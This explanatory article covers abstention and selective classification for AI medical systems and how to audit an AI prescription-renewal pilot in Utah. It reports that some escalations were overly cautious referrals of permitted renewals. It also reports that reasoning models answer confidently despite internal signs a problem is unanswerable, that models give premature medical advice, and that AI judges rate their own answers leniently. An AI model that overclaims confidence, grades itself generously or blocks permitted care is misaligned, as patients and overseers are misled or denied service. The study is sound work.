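A company that does not want to put a price on each mistake can instead look at how the error rate changes as the system declines more cases. This approach is called *selective classification*. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies it to neural networks, pairing a classifier f with a selection function g, which is 1 when the system answers and 0 when it abstains. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the system answers. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those cases, which is the error rate if every error counts as 1. The *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage.

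If a service approves everyone it doesn't refer, coverage is the share of applicants it admits and selective risk is the leak share. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants are ineligible, and the service refers the most suspicious forms first.

| Coverage | Referred | Ineligible people admitted | Leak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50 | 5.0% |
| 95% | 50 | 34 | 3.6% |
| 90% | 100 | 28 | 3.1% |
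| 80% | 200 | 24 | 3.0% |
| 40% | 600 | 12 | 3.0% |

The first 50 referrals stop 16 ineligible people. After 200 referrals, the remaining 800 forms are identical, so the service can only choose among them at random. Further referrals reduce the number of people it serves without reducing the leak share. If the company's target is 1%, the service cannot reach it by abstaining.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the risk-coverage curve. A developer can fix the highest acceptable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. A regulator would probably prefer the first, while a company with few clinicians to take referrals may have to use the second.

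Geifman and El-Yaniv's method also offers a guarantee. The developer chooses a target risk and a small probability of exceeding it, and the method uses a labelled sample to set when the system abstains. For a renewal service, labelling means establishing who in the sample was actually ineligible. If the labels come from doctors who read only the patients' answers, Joan is labelled eligible. The guarantee then limits how often the system disagrees with those doctors, and the system's leak share could be much higher than that limit.

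### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods can also produce a set of possible answers. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) summarises the standard procedure. The developer gives each of n calibration cases a score for how badly the true answer fits. For an error rate α, the cut-off is the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉th lowest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 cases and α = 2%, that is the 980th lowest. For a new patient, the software keeps every answer that scores no higher than the cut-off. The service approves the patient if only "eligible" remains, and refers the patient if "ineligible" remains or no answer does.

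The set will contain the true answer at least 98% of the time, averaged over all patients. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because if 2% of patients are ineligible, a service that returned "eligible" for everyone would meet it while admitting every ineligible patient.

Other conformal methods limit how often the system both answers and is wrong. A service could satisfy such a limit of 2% by approving only 20 of 1,000 applicants and being wrong about all 20. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* therefore aims for a conditional guarantee on the error rate among the cases the model answers. This rate is closer to the leak share.

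Like conformal p-values, these guarantees hold only if future users resemble the calibration sample. They also require the software to stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small language models with a 90% target, and the sets contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the settings matched the calibration settings. The guarantee didn't hold under other settings, even with the same trained model and questions. A company that changes its model's configuration therefore needs to recalibrate, even if its patients haven't changed.

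### How well language models abstain

Many AI agents have no explicit estimate of *q*, and the language model decides whether it has enough information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of this ability. It tests 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. One example asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions have false premises, depend on recent events or have no agreed answer. The researchers also deleted the background from some mathematics and science problems, leaving only the final question.

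Recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained, ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable facts to nearly zero on medical cases with missing information. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. Surprisingly, training models to reason made them abstain 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Their reasoning often included expressions of uncertainty, but they then gave a definite answer. A prompt describing when to abstain helped models both with and without reasoning training.

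Kirichenko and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, which is that this training rewards definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found internal signs that reasoning models had detected that a problem was unsolvable, although their answers didn't indicate this. Higher reasoning effort still reduced abstention across the newer GPT-5.4 family in *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), a test of instructions to robots.

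The latest models differ widely in how often they abstain. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. A second version of each question replaced the right answer with another wrong one. With the right answer present, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only five percentage points on average. The largest increases were about 11 points, for Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

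Some of that caution may be justified, since a model that can't identify the correct answer can't determine whether the list includes it. Still, a company that switched to a more cautious model could refer a much larger share of patients without catching many more who are ineligible.

The wording of the instructions has a similar effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. Moon also describes an earlier experiment in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75%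 and 90%, they still scored worse than if they had abstained every time.

So it would be unwise to write "refer if the risk exceeds 2%" in a prompt and assume the model will comply. Ordinary code can apply the threshold exactly, but it needs a good probability to compare with it. When Moon adjusted the models' confidence estimates on one collection of trivia questions and used them on another, the code's decisions at the 75% threshold scored worse than offering "I abstain".

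*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) found that the reliability of medical confidence scores also varies with the specialty and type of question. Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that models gave patients from unfamiliar contexts the same confidence scores as textbook cases.

### Medical cases with something missing

*MediQ* (2024) was an early test of whether models could gather missing medical information. One program plays the patient and another plays the expert, which starts with only part of the case. The expert has separate modules for deciding whether to keep asking, writing the next question and giving the final answer, according to *ALFA* (2025), a later project on training models to ask better questions. Llama-3 and GPT-4, the leading models *MediQ* tested, struggled to get the information they needed.

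HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and grading criteria developed with 262 physicians. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models improved rapidly on HealthBench overall but remained unreliable at seeking missing context.

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, used 861 of these questions to find out when models give specific guidance too soon. When information was missing, the five models did so in 5% to 36% of cases that sounded urgent and in 73% to 96% of cases where nothing sounded dangerous. In one of the cases that didn't sound dangerous, a patient described recurrent hand tremors, and a model offered a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice without enough context.

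This is the most worrying result for renewals, because an unsuitable renewal rarely seems urgent. Joan, for example, feels well and wants the same tablets as before. A prompt telling the models to ask, abstain or escalate when appropriate reduced the overall rate of premature answers by only four to eight percentage points. It didn't make the models noticeably more hesitant on questions that already contained enough information.

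*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested newer models by deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 HealthBench conversations. When models from other companies judged the answers, Claude Opus 4.8 responded too confidently in 8% of cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Handler and colleagues, because the conversations weren't limited to harmless-sounding ones and some could still be answered after the deletion.

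The AI judges may also have been too lenient. On a sample of 50 answers, they approved between 66% and 84%, while the stricter of two independent clinicians approved 52%. GPT-5.5's rate of overconfident answers was 14% when it judged itself and 30% when the other three models judged it. A company that uses one model to interview patients and a related model to grade the interviews could easily overestimate how cautious its service is.

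Multiple-choice tests give similar results. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely chose "I abstain" even when the question was hidden. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) found that an explicit abstention option made models abstain more safely, while larger models and more elaborate prompts brought little improvement.

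Models do better when the task states which facts they need. *PSEBench* (2026) includes 1,362 reports of patient-safety incidents, each with a missing fact, and lets models ask for it. The leading Claude, Gemini and GPT models asked about one question per report. Models specialised in medicine almost never asked. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, usually asked four or more questions but rarely found the missing fact. This is a good reason for a renewal service to give the model a list of required facts for each drug, with "unknown" as a possible value, and have code check that none is blank.

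### Choosing the next question

The service can also ask again instead of approving or referring. A question is worth asking if its answer could change what the service does. Its value is the expected loss from the best decision now minus the expected loss from the best decision after the answer. If the service would refer the patient whatever the answer, the question has no value for this decision, though a clinician might still want to know the answer.

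In an example with invented figures, 1,000 patients use apixaban, as Martin does, and mention no painkiller. Fifty of them regularly take one that makes bleeding more likely, and the service should refer those 50. If it asks about Aleve, Advil, Motrin and aspirin by name, 40 of the 50 say yes, as do 19 of the others, who perhaps took a tablet once last year. If it asks about *new* painkillers, 10 of the 50 say yes, as do 19 of the others. As before, a wrongful approval counts as 50 times as bad as a needless referral.

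| Policy | Needless referrals | Wrongful approvals | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 0 | 50 | 2,500 |
| Refer everyone | 950 | 0 | 950 |
| Ask by brand name, refer anyone who says yes | 19 | 10 | 519 |
| Ask about new painkillers, refer anyone who says yes | 19 | 40 | 2,019 |

If the service doesn't ask a question, referring everyone gives the lowest total loss. Asking about the painkillers by brand name reduces that loss by 950 − 519 = 431, equivalent to 0.43 of a needless referral per patient, which is well worth a few seconds of the patient's time. If the patient answers "no", the chance that they take one of these painkillers is 10/941, about 1.1%, which is low enough for the service to approve.

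The question about new painkillers has no value here, because after a "no" the chance is still 40/971, or 4.1%, and the service should still refer the patient. If it treated that "no" as reassuring, it would do much worse than by referring everyone without asking.

Repeating a question rarely provides much new evidence, because a patient who misunderstood it the first time will probably misunderstand it again. Two questions that each catch 80% of cases will together catch fewer than 96% if the same people tend to answer both wrongly. Rephrasing helps if the wording caused the error. But even with the wording that best identified kidney disease in earlier research, which caught 19.5% of cases, a "no" would lower the probability of disease for someone of Joan's age only from 39% to 34%.

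Asking for a recent kidney test result can help far more. If such tests missed only 2% of people with the disease, a normal result would lower the probability that Joan has the disease to about 1.3%, and the service could renew her tablets.

Language models don't reliably make these choices on their own. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) found that a model can detect that something is missing without identifying what it is. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) gave three models 50 synthetic medical cases, each at four levels of completeness. At each level, a model could diagnose, ask for one more fact, or hand the case to a clinician. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. One model, Qwen, asked for more information in half of the complete cases.

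Yang and Wu also compared the facts Qwen chose to ask for with facts picked at random. Qwen made a diagnosis 68% of the time after getting the fact it had chosen and 57% of the time after a random one, though that difference was statistically uncertain. Its diagnoses were right about equally often, 65% and 67% of the time respectively. A follow-up question can therefore make a model more likely to decide without making it more accurate. A renewal service should check how its extra questions affect wrongful approvals as well as completed renewals.

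Follow-up questions can also reveal which answer passes. If the service asks "Are you sure?" only after a disqualifying answer, a patient who wants the tablets will see which answer to change. The service can avoid this by asking for the same details whichever answer the patient gives.

### Fixed triggers and model judgement

A service can escalate on fixed triggers, such as a user reporting that she is pregnant, or leave the decision to the model. Fixed triggers are predictable and easy to audit, but they cover only what somebody thought to list. A model can respond to unexpected remarks, such as when a patient on apixaban mentions in passing that her stools have turned black, which can be a sign of bleeding.

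Handler and colleagues found that models were much better at responding to signs of danger than at noticing missing information in a harmless-looking case. This suggests that fixed triggers should cover missing facts, so that a lisinopril request with no recent kidney result never depends on the model's judgement. The model can check the patient's messages for warning signs.

The safest design lets the model add referrals but never cancel one that a trigger requires. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are ineligible, and the triggers refer 30 of them along with 48 eligible people. If the model refers six more ineligible people and 36 more eligible ones, it makes six needless referrals for each additional ineligible person it catches. That is worthwhile when a wrongful approval is 50 times as bad as a needless referral.

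Different problems also need different people. A possible scheme would be:

| What the service finds | Next step |
|---|---|
| Signs of serious bleeding | Tell the patient to get urgent care and alert a clinician at once |
| A dose that differs from the pharmacy record | Ask for a photograph of the latest label, then refer if the conflict remains |
| No recent kidney result | Order the test and involve a clinician if the result is abnormal or the patient doesn't attend |
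| A painkiller that the patient can't name | Ask for a photograph of the packet |
| A new diagnosis that affects the drug | Book a clinician who can see the patient's records |

The service should pass on the reason for the referral as well as the transcript. *EARS* (2026) applies the same idea to teams of AI agents, where one agent's explanation for abstaining helps coordinate the others. A clinician can start from a note that reads "no kidney test found; patient reports no kidney disease; not confirmed", but not from one that reads only "low confidence".

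### What the reviewer can find out

Chow's rule treats a referral as the end of the problem, as if the clinician always made the right decision. But a reviewer who sees only the transcript has the same unverified answers as the AI. Let *d* be the share of ineligible patients whom the reviewer recognises, and suppose the reviewer approves all the eligible ones. The expected cost of a referral is then a(1 − q) + bq(1 − d), and the service should refer when

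**q > a / (a + bd)**

| Ineligible patients the reviewer recognises (*d*) | Threshold when a wrongful approval is 50 times as bad |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 0% | Referral is never worthwhile |

A reviewer who sees only the transcript may recognise almost none of the patients with an undisclosed condition, so referring more patients to that reviewer takes up time and prevents few mistakes. The company can raise *d* by giving the reviewer access to health records, the power to order tests, and time to call the patient, so the formula isn't a reason to approve these patients instead. A phone call alone might reveal that Martin takes naproxen, but it wouldn't reveal kidney disease that nobody has tested for.

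### While the patient waits

Referrals also take time. Suppose a service refers 150 patients a day and its clinicians can review 100. The backlog grows by 50 a day, so after 20 working days a new referral joins a queue of 1,000 and waits ten working days. Yang and Wu warn that inappropriate referrals could delay care and add to clinicians' workload. There seem to be no published figures on how often patients at AI renewal services run out of medicine while they wait.

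The harm depends on the drug. A few days without a statin probably matter little, but the US labels for apixaban and metoprolol, two of Martin's medicines, warn against stopping them abruptly because this can lead to a stroke or a heart attack in some patients. Ineligible patients face the same danger. The AI shouldn't make the decision for them because they are out of scope, but they may still need the drug that day.

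The harm from a needless referral therefore rises as the patient's supply runs down. If it rises from 1 to 10 while the harm from a wrongful approval stays at 50, the threshold goes from 2% to 10/60, about 17%. An understaffed company that followed the formula literally could approve riskier patients because its own queue was slow.

A short supply with a referral is often better than a full renewal or making the patient wait. Suppose a patient has no tablets left and a 5% chance of being ineligible. The expected harm is 50 × 5%, or 2.5, for a 90-day renewal and at least 10 × 95%, or 9.5, for making the patient wait. If the harm from a wrongful approval builds up evenly, a 14-day supply carries 14/90 of the renewal's expected harm, or about 0.4. Adding the ordinary burden of a referral (0.95) brings the total to about 1.3. This calculation doesn't apply to a patient with signs of bleeding,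 who needs a clinician the same day because the next tablet could cause the harm.

The service also needs a rule for when no clinician responds in time. Automatic approval would grant every renewal that clinicians had neglected to review, while automatic refusal could leave patients without medicine. It would be safer to alert a second clinician before the short supply runs out, and to message the patient with the deadline for a decision and a number to call if they haven't heard by then.

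## Measuring how many ineligible users got through

Utah has published figures on how often physicians agree with Doctronic's AI. The physicians judged each renewal on what the patient had told the AI, so the figures don't measure the leak share, the fraction of admitted users who are out of scope. Measuring it requires checking whether the patients' answers were true.

### The first five months

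The state released its first results in May 2026. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* lists complications and the need for new laboratory work among the reasons for escalation. Fierce Healthcare reports that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

The first reviewer agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed those cases and usually thought the renewal could go ahead without the extra information. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate based on the information the AI had gathered.

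Physicians supported 69% of the escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) calls the results "very reasonable" and repeats the state's explanation that these patients got a telehealth appointment with a human. The state welcomed the caution in a new system.

For 1,000 cases, the percentages work out as follows.

| AI's decision | Physicians' view | Cases |
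|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% figure is generous because only the doubtful cases got a second opinion. If second physicians had also read the 655 undisputed renewals and questioned 5% of them (33 cases), the figure would still have been 97%. It would be more useful to know the outcomes of the 65 cases where the first physician wanted more information. If the missing laboratory results mostly came back normal, the AI was probably right to recommend renewal.

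Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither it nor TechTarget gives the number of cases. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives some later counts, summarising data that Doctronic reported to the state and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained. From January to September the service received 2,317 refill requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern.

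Fewer than 600 out of 2,317 is about a quarter, well below 72%, probably because the two figures have different denominators. Many requests may have ended before the AI reached a decision, for example because the drug wasn't on the list or the applicant gave up. Nobody has published how many of those applicants were ineligible.

If the 13 cases are the 3% in which neither physician agreed, the physicians reviewed about 430 recommended renewals. With a sample of that size, the true rate of such cases could be between 1.6% and 5.1%.

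The disagreements between Doctronic's AI and its clinicians seem to have been fairly mild, as Doctronic rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". These ratings can't cover cases in which the AI and the physician agreed but were both wrong. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. An outside security test found potential weaknesses under adversarial use, though the office considered harm to typical users unlikely.

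### Two readers of the same interview

A physician who reads the same interview as the AI will usually miss the same undisclosed illness, so the pilot would count Joan's renewal as a success. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who made a similar point about escalation in JAMA Internal Medicine: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see."

A little algebra shows how weak the link between agreement and the leak share can be. Let L be the leak share among the renewals the AI recommends. Reviewers object to a fraction *d* of the ineligible patients and a fraction *e* of the eligible ones. Then

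**share of renewals with an objection = dL + e(1 − L)**

Doctronic's first reviewers objected to 9%. Very different leak shares could produce that figure.

| Leak share (L) | Objections to ineligible patients (*d*) | Objections to eligible patients (*e*) | All objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 7.3% | 9% |
| 10% | 45% | 5% | 9% |
| 30% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

In the last row, the reviewers can't tell the two groups apart, so they would object to 9% of renewals whatever the leak share was. Rearranging the formula gives L = (objections − *e*)/(*d* − *e*), so an auditor who knew *d* and *e* could calculate the leak share. But finding *d* and *e* requires some cases in which the auditor knows the truth independently.

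If the physicians' verdicts were all correct, the leak share in the 1,000 cases above would be 22/720, or 3%, and the service would have stopped 193 of 215 ineligible applicants, or 90%. If another 50 of the renewed patients had a disqualifying condition that they didn't mention, the leak share would be 10% and the service would have stopped only 73% of ineligible applicants, but every percentage the state published would be the same.

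Agreement is still worth measuring. In its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is good evidence that the AI interprets an interview about as well as a physician does, which it must do to be fit for the job.

### The review phases

Doctronic's signed agreement and the state's description of Legion Health's psychiatric pilot set out similar reviews.

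| Phase | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physicians review every decision for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy gets the renewal | Physicians review the first 250 requests before dispatch; agreement must exceed 98% |
| 2 | Physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients afterwards | Physicians review the next 1,000 requests afterwards; agreement must exceed 99% |
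| 3 | Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month | Monthly random sampling |

The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed for the Doctronic pilot refers to "the first 250 patients processed through the system", which means 250 overall. Nonalgorithmic and Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* instead describe 250 reviews for each class of medicine. The signed text is the better authority, though the office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the state may have changed the count later.

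Fierce Healthcare also reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample in phase two, but under the agreement, physicians review all 1,000 patients in that phase and sampling starts in phase three. The 10% figure probably applies to phase three.

The pilot stayed in phase one for longer than a count of 250 might suggest. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that human doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to fully automate refills soon. The phase may have lasted this long because the agreement counts patients, and many of Doctronic's patients return for a second or third prescription.

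Cabrera (2026) reports in *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program* that the state may change or cancel the pilot if it misses its safety benchmarks. But the signed agreement sets no pass marks. It lists only what Doctronic must measure, such as the approval rate and the rate of agreement with physicians. Doctronic would have failed the first phase under Legion's 98% standard, since 91% and 97% are both below it.

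Under the agreement, reviewers also assess the "accuracy of medication history taking". Taken literally, that would require comparing the interview with another source, such as a health record or a call to the patient, but the agreement doesn't specify one. The agreement also provides for another language model to check every conversation, but that model would have no better evidence of Joan's kidney disease than the first model.

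### What 250 cases can show

Suppose reviewers find no failures in n cases. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

**f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n**

For 250 cases this is 1.2%, so even if the first phase had no failures, the service could still be failing one patient in 84.

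Legion's thresholds allow some failures. Agreement above 98% on 250 requests means at most four disagreements, and agreement above 99% on 1,000 requests means at most nine.

| Result | Highest true rate still compatible with it |
|---|---|
| 0 failures in 250 | 1.2% |
| 4 failures in 250 | 3.6% |
| 0 failures in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 9 failures in 1,000 | 1.6% |

An AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass Legion's first phase about one time in eight but would almost certainly fail the second. Together, the two phases therefore test agreement fairly strictly, but they put no limit on the leak share.

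The calculation also assumes that the 250 cases are a random sample of future ones, but early users of a new AI service may be younger or healthier than later ones. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges an "unknown self-selection bias" among the pilot's users. Repeat customers also reduce the amount of evidence, since three renewals for one patient with an undiagnosed illness will probably all go wrong for the same reason.

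The drug list has 192 entries, so 250 patients amount to about 1.3 per entry. The list covers at least nine classes of medicine, which makes about 28 patients per class if they are evenly spread, and no failures in 28 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of 10%. According to some accounts, there were 250 patients per class, which would be much better for drugs that few people request, such as those that prevent blood clots.

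### Checking patients against records and blood tests

The most direct way to measure the leak share is to draw a random sample of admitted users and check whether each was eligible on the day of the renewal. The auditor first needs a written eligibility rule, because Doctronic's agreement doesn't define "stable".

For each patient in the sample, the auditor would collect the hospital and clinic records, recent laboratory results and the full pharmacy history, and order any relevant test whose result is missing. A clinician who hasn't seen the AI's decision would then apply the rule. Relying on records alone would understate the leak share, because records omit many conditions. If they contain only half of the disqualifying conditions, a true leak share of 2% will look like 1%.

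Blood tests can instead overcount ineligible patients. Suppose 15 of 1,520 patients are ineligible and the test wrongly flags 2% of the others. It will flag about 30 eligible patients, twice the number who are actually ineligible, so the auditor has to repeat every abnormal test before counting it.

Patients can also decline to take part. Suppose the auditor approaches 1,000 admitted users, 700 agree, and seven of those are ineligible. The leak share is 1% if the other 300 are ineligible at the same rate, but 2.2% if 5% of them are ineligible. People who hid something have a reason to decline, so the service should ask everyone to consent to a possible audit before the interview. That would probably also discourage some false answers, as the theory of random checks predicts.

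### Scripted patients

A regulator could also send scripted patients to a renewal service, as journalists did with British online pharmacies. These would be volunteers with a known disqualifying condition, which half would disclose and half would conceal.

This test would be harder to arrange in Utah than in Britain because Doctronic checks applicants' identities and pharmacy histories. The testers would need real prescriptions, and somebody would have to cancel each renewal before the pharmacy filled it. But the test would measure how often the service stops ineligible patients who disclose their condition, which no review of ordinary cases can do. If the service stopped 40 of 50 such volunteers, the estimated rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 66% to 90%.

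Scripted interviews could also go into the physicians' review queue without their knowledge. The share of ineligible testers the physicians object to would estimate *d*, the missing number in the earlier formula. That share would probably be close to zero for testers who conceal their condition.

The method can't measure the leak share by itself because the regulator chooses how many testers are ineligible. An auditor would have to combine the results with estimates of how common each condition is among real applicants and how many applicants know about it and disclose it.

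### Hospital visits and refused users

Doctronic has said publicly that the pilot has had no adverse events, according to Nonalgorithmic. Its agreement requires it to report any harm it "becomes aware" of. A patient who goes to hospital with kidney failure might never tell the company that renewed her tablets, so an auditor should look for such cases in hospital and death records.

Comparing hospital admission rates probably wouldn't reveal a small number of ineligible patients. Suppose 10,000 patients get a renewal and 2% of them, or 200, would go to hospital in the next 90 days anyway. If 1% of the patients are ineligible and 5% of those go to hospital because of the renewal, that adds five admissions, but a total of 200 typically varies by about 14 in either direction by chance.

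Individual cases would be more informative. If a patient on lisinopril goes to hospital with dangerously high potassium, the auditor can check the interview to see whether the AI asked about her kidneys and what she answered. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point, so the records should exist.

The auditor also needs to check people the service refused, because checking only admitted users can't show how many ineligible applicants it stopped. Suppose the service admits 720 of 1,000 applicants and refuses 280, and a sample from each group shows that 2% of those admitted and 40% of those refused were ineligible. The service then admits about 14 ineligible people and stops 112, or 89% of all ineligible applicants. It also admits 706 eligible people, or 81% of all eligible applicants, and refuses 168.

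Doctronic's physicians have already reviewed the escalated cases, but they relied on the same interviews. A patient whose escalation looked overly cautious may have had an undisclosed condition, so the AI would have been right by accident. The telehealth appointments could help settle this if the clinicians ordered tests and recorded what they found. The audit should also include people who never reached the interview, such as those whose pill bottle the software couldn't read.

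### How many patients to check

An auditor could show that the leak share is below 1% by checking 299 randomly chosen patients and finding none who were ineligible. But a service with a true leak share of 0.5% would fail this test 78% of the time. It would be fairer to check about 1,950 patients and allow up to 12 who are ineligible. A service at 0.5% would then pass about four times in five, and one at 1% would still pass less than 5% of the time.

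If the aim is to estimate the leak share rather than to pass or fail the service, the usual formula for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is

**n = 1.96² × L(1 − L) / m²**

Estimating a leak share of about 1% with a margin of half a percentage point requires a sample of 1,521 patients. Halving the margin to a quarter of a point requires about 6,100. An auditor who wants separate estimates for three age groups, rather than one for the whole service, would need about three times as many patients.

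By September, the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals. Even if an auditor had checked 600 different patients and found six who were ineligible, the 95% range would have been 0.4% to 2.2%. At 500 renewals a month, the 10% sample in phase three would give 50 cases a month, so it would take about two and a half years to reach 1,521.

A much smaller audit could detect a large problem, though. An earlier rough calculation put the leak share for kidney disease at about 20% if a single question was the only check. If that is roughly right for Doctronic's patients on lisinopril, blood tests for 100 of them would find about 20 cases, and the 95% range for the share would be 13% to 29%. If the tests found only one or two cases, the concern about Joan would be much weaker. The audit would cost little compared with the rest of the pilot and could come first.

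### Mello's criticism and the outside evaluators

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the evaluation plan in JAMA Health Forum in March 2026. According to Stanford Law School's summary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she objected that there was limited evidence from before launch, no plan for an independent evaluation afterwards, and no plan to publish the company's own findings.

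The signed agreement largely supports this. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports and share its benchmark results with the medical board. But its own physicians do the reviews, and nothing requires an outside check. The state could reply that it wrote the agreement for an early pilot and kept the power to ask for more.

The state has since published the five-month results, in May, and its slides for the medical board list an independent evaluation and "third-party validation of reported data" among the changes. The slides also list Mello as a member of the state's healthcare AI advisory group. In October, Stevens (2026) reported on the outside evaluators and the newest pilots in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians, not an official auditor, carried out the state's review of Doctronic's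 figures.

How much the evaluators add depends on what they can see. If they only reread the interviews, they can catch biased or careless reviews by the company's physicians, which is useful when those physicians have a stake in the result. To find patients like Joan, they would need records, blood tests, and perhaps more time than ten volunteers have.

TechTarget reports that Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a system after its approval without the same scrutiny. Doctronic is already discussing one such change. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases that physicians thought it had escalated needlessly.

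In the 1,000 cases above, that would add 87 renewals and raise the first physicians' agreement with the AI's recommendations from 91% to 92%. But suppose 17 of the 87 patients had a disqualifying condition they didn't mention, and the only other ineligible patients were the 22 whom both physicians had questioned. The leak share would then rise from 3% to 4.8%. An auditor would therefore have to measure the leak share again after the change, however well the new version agreed with the physicians.
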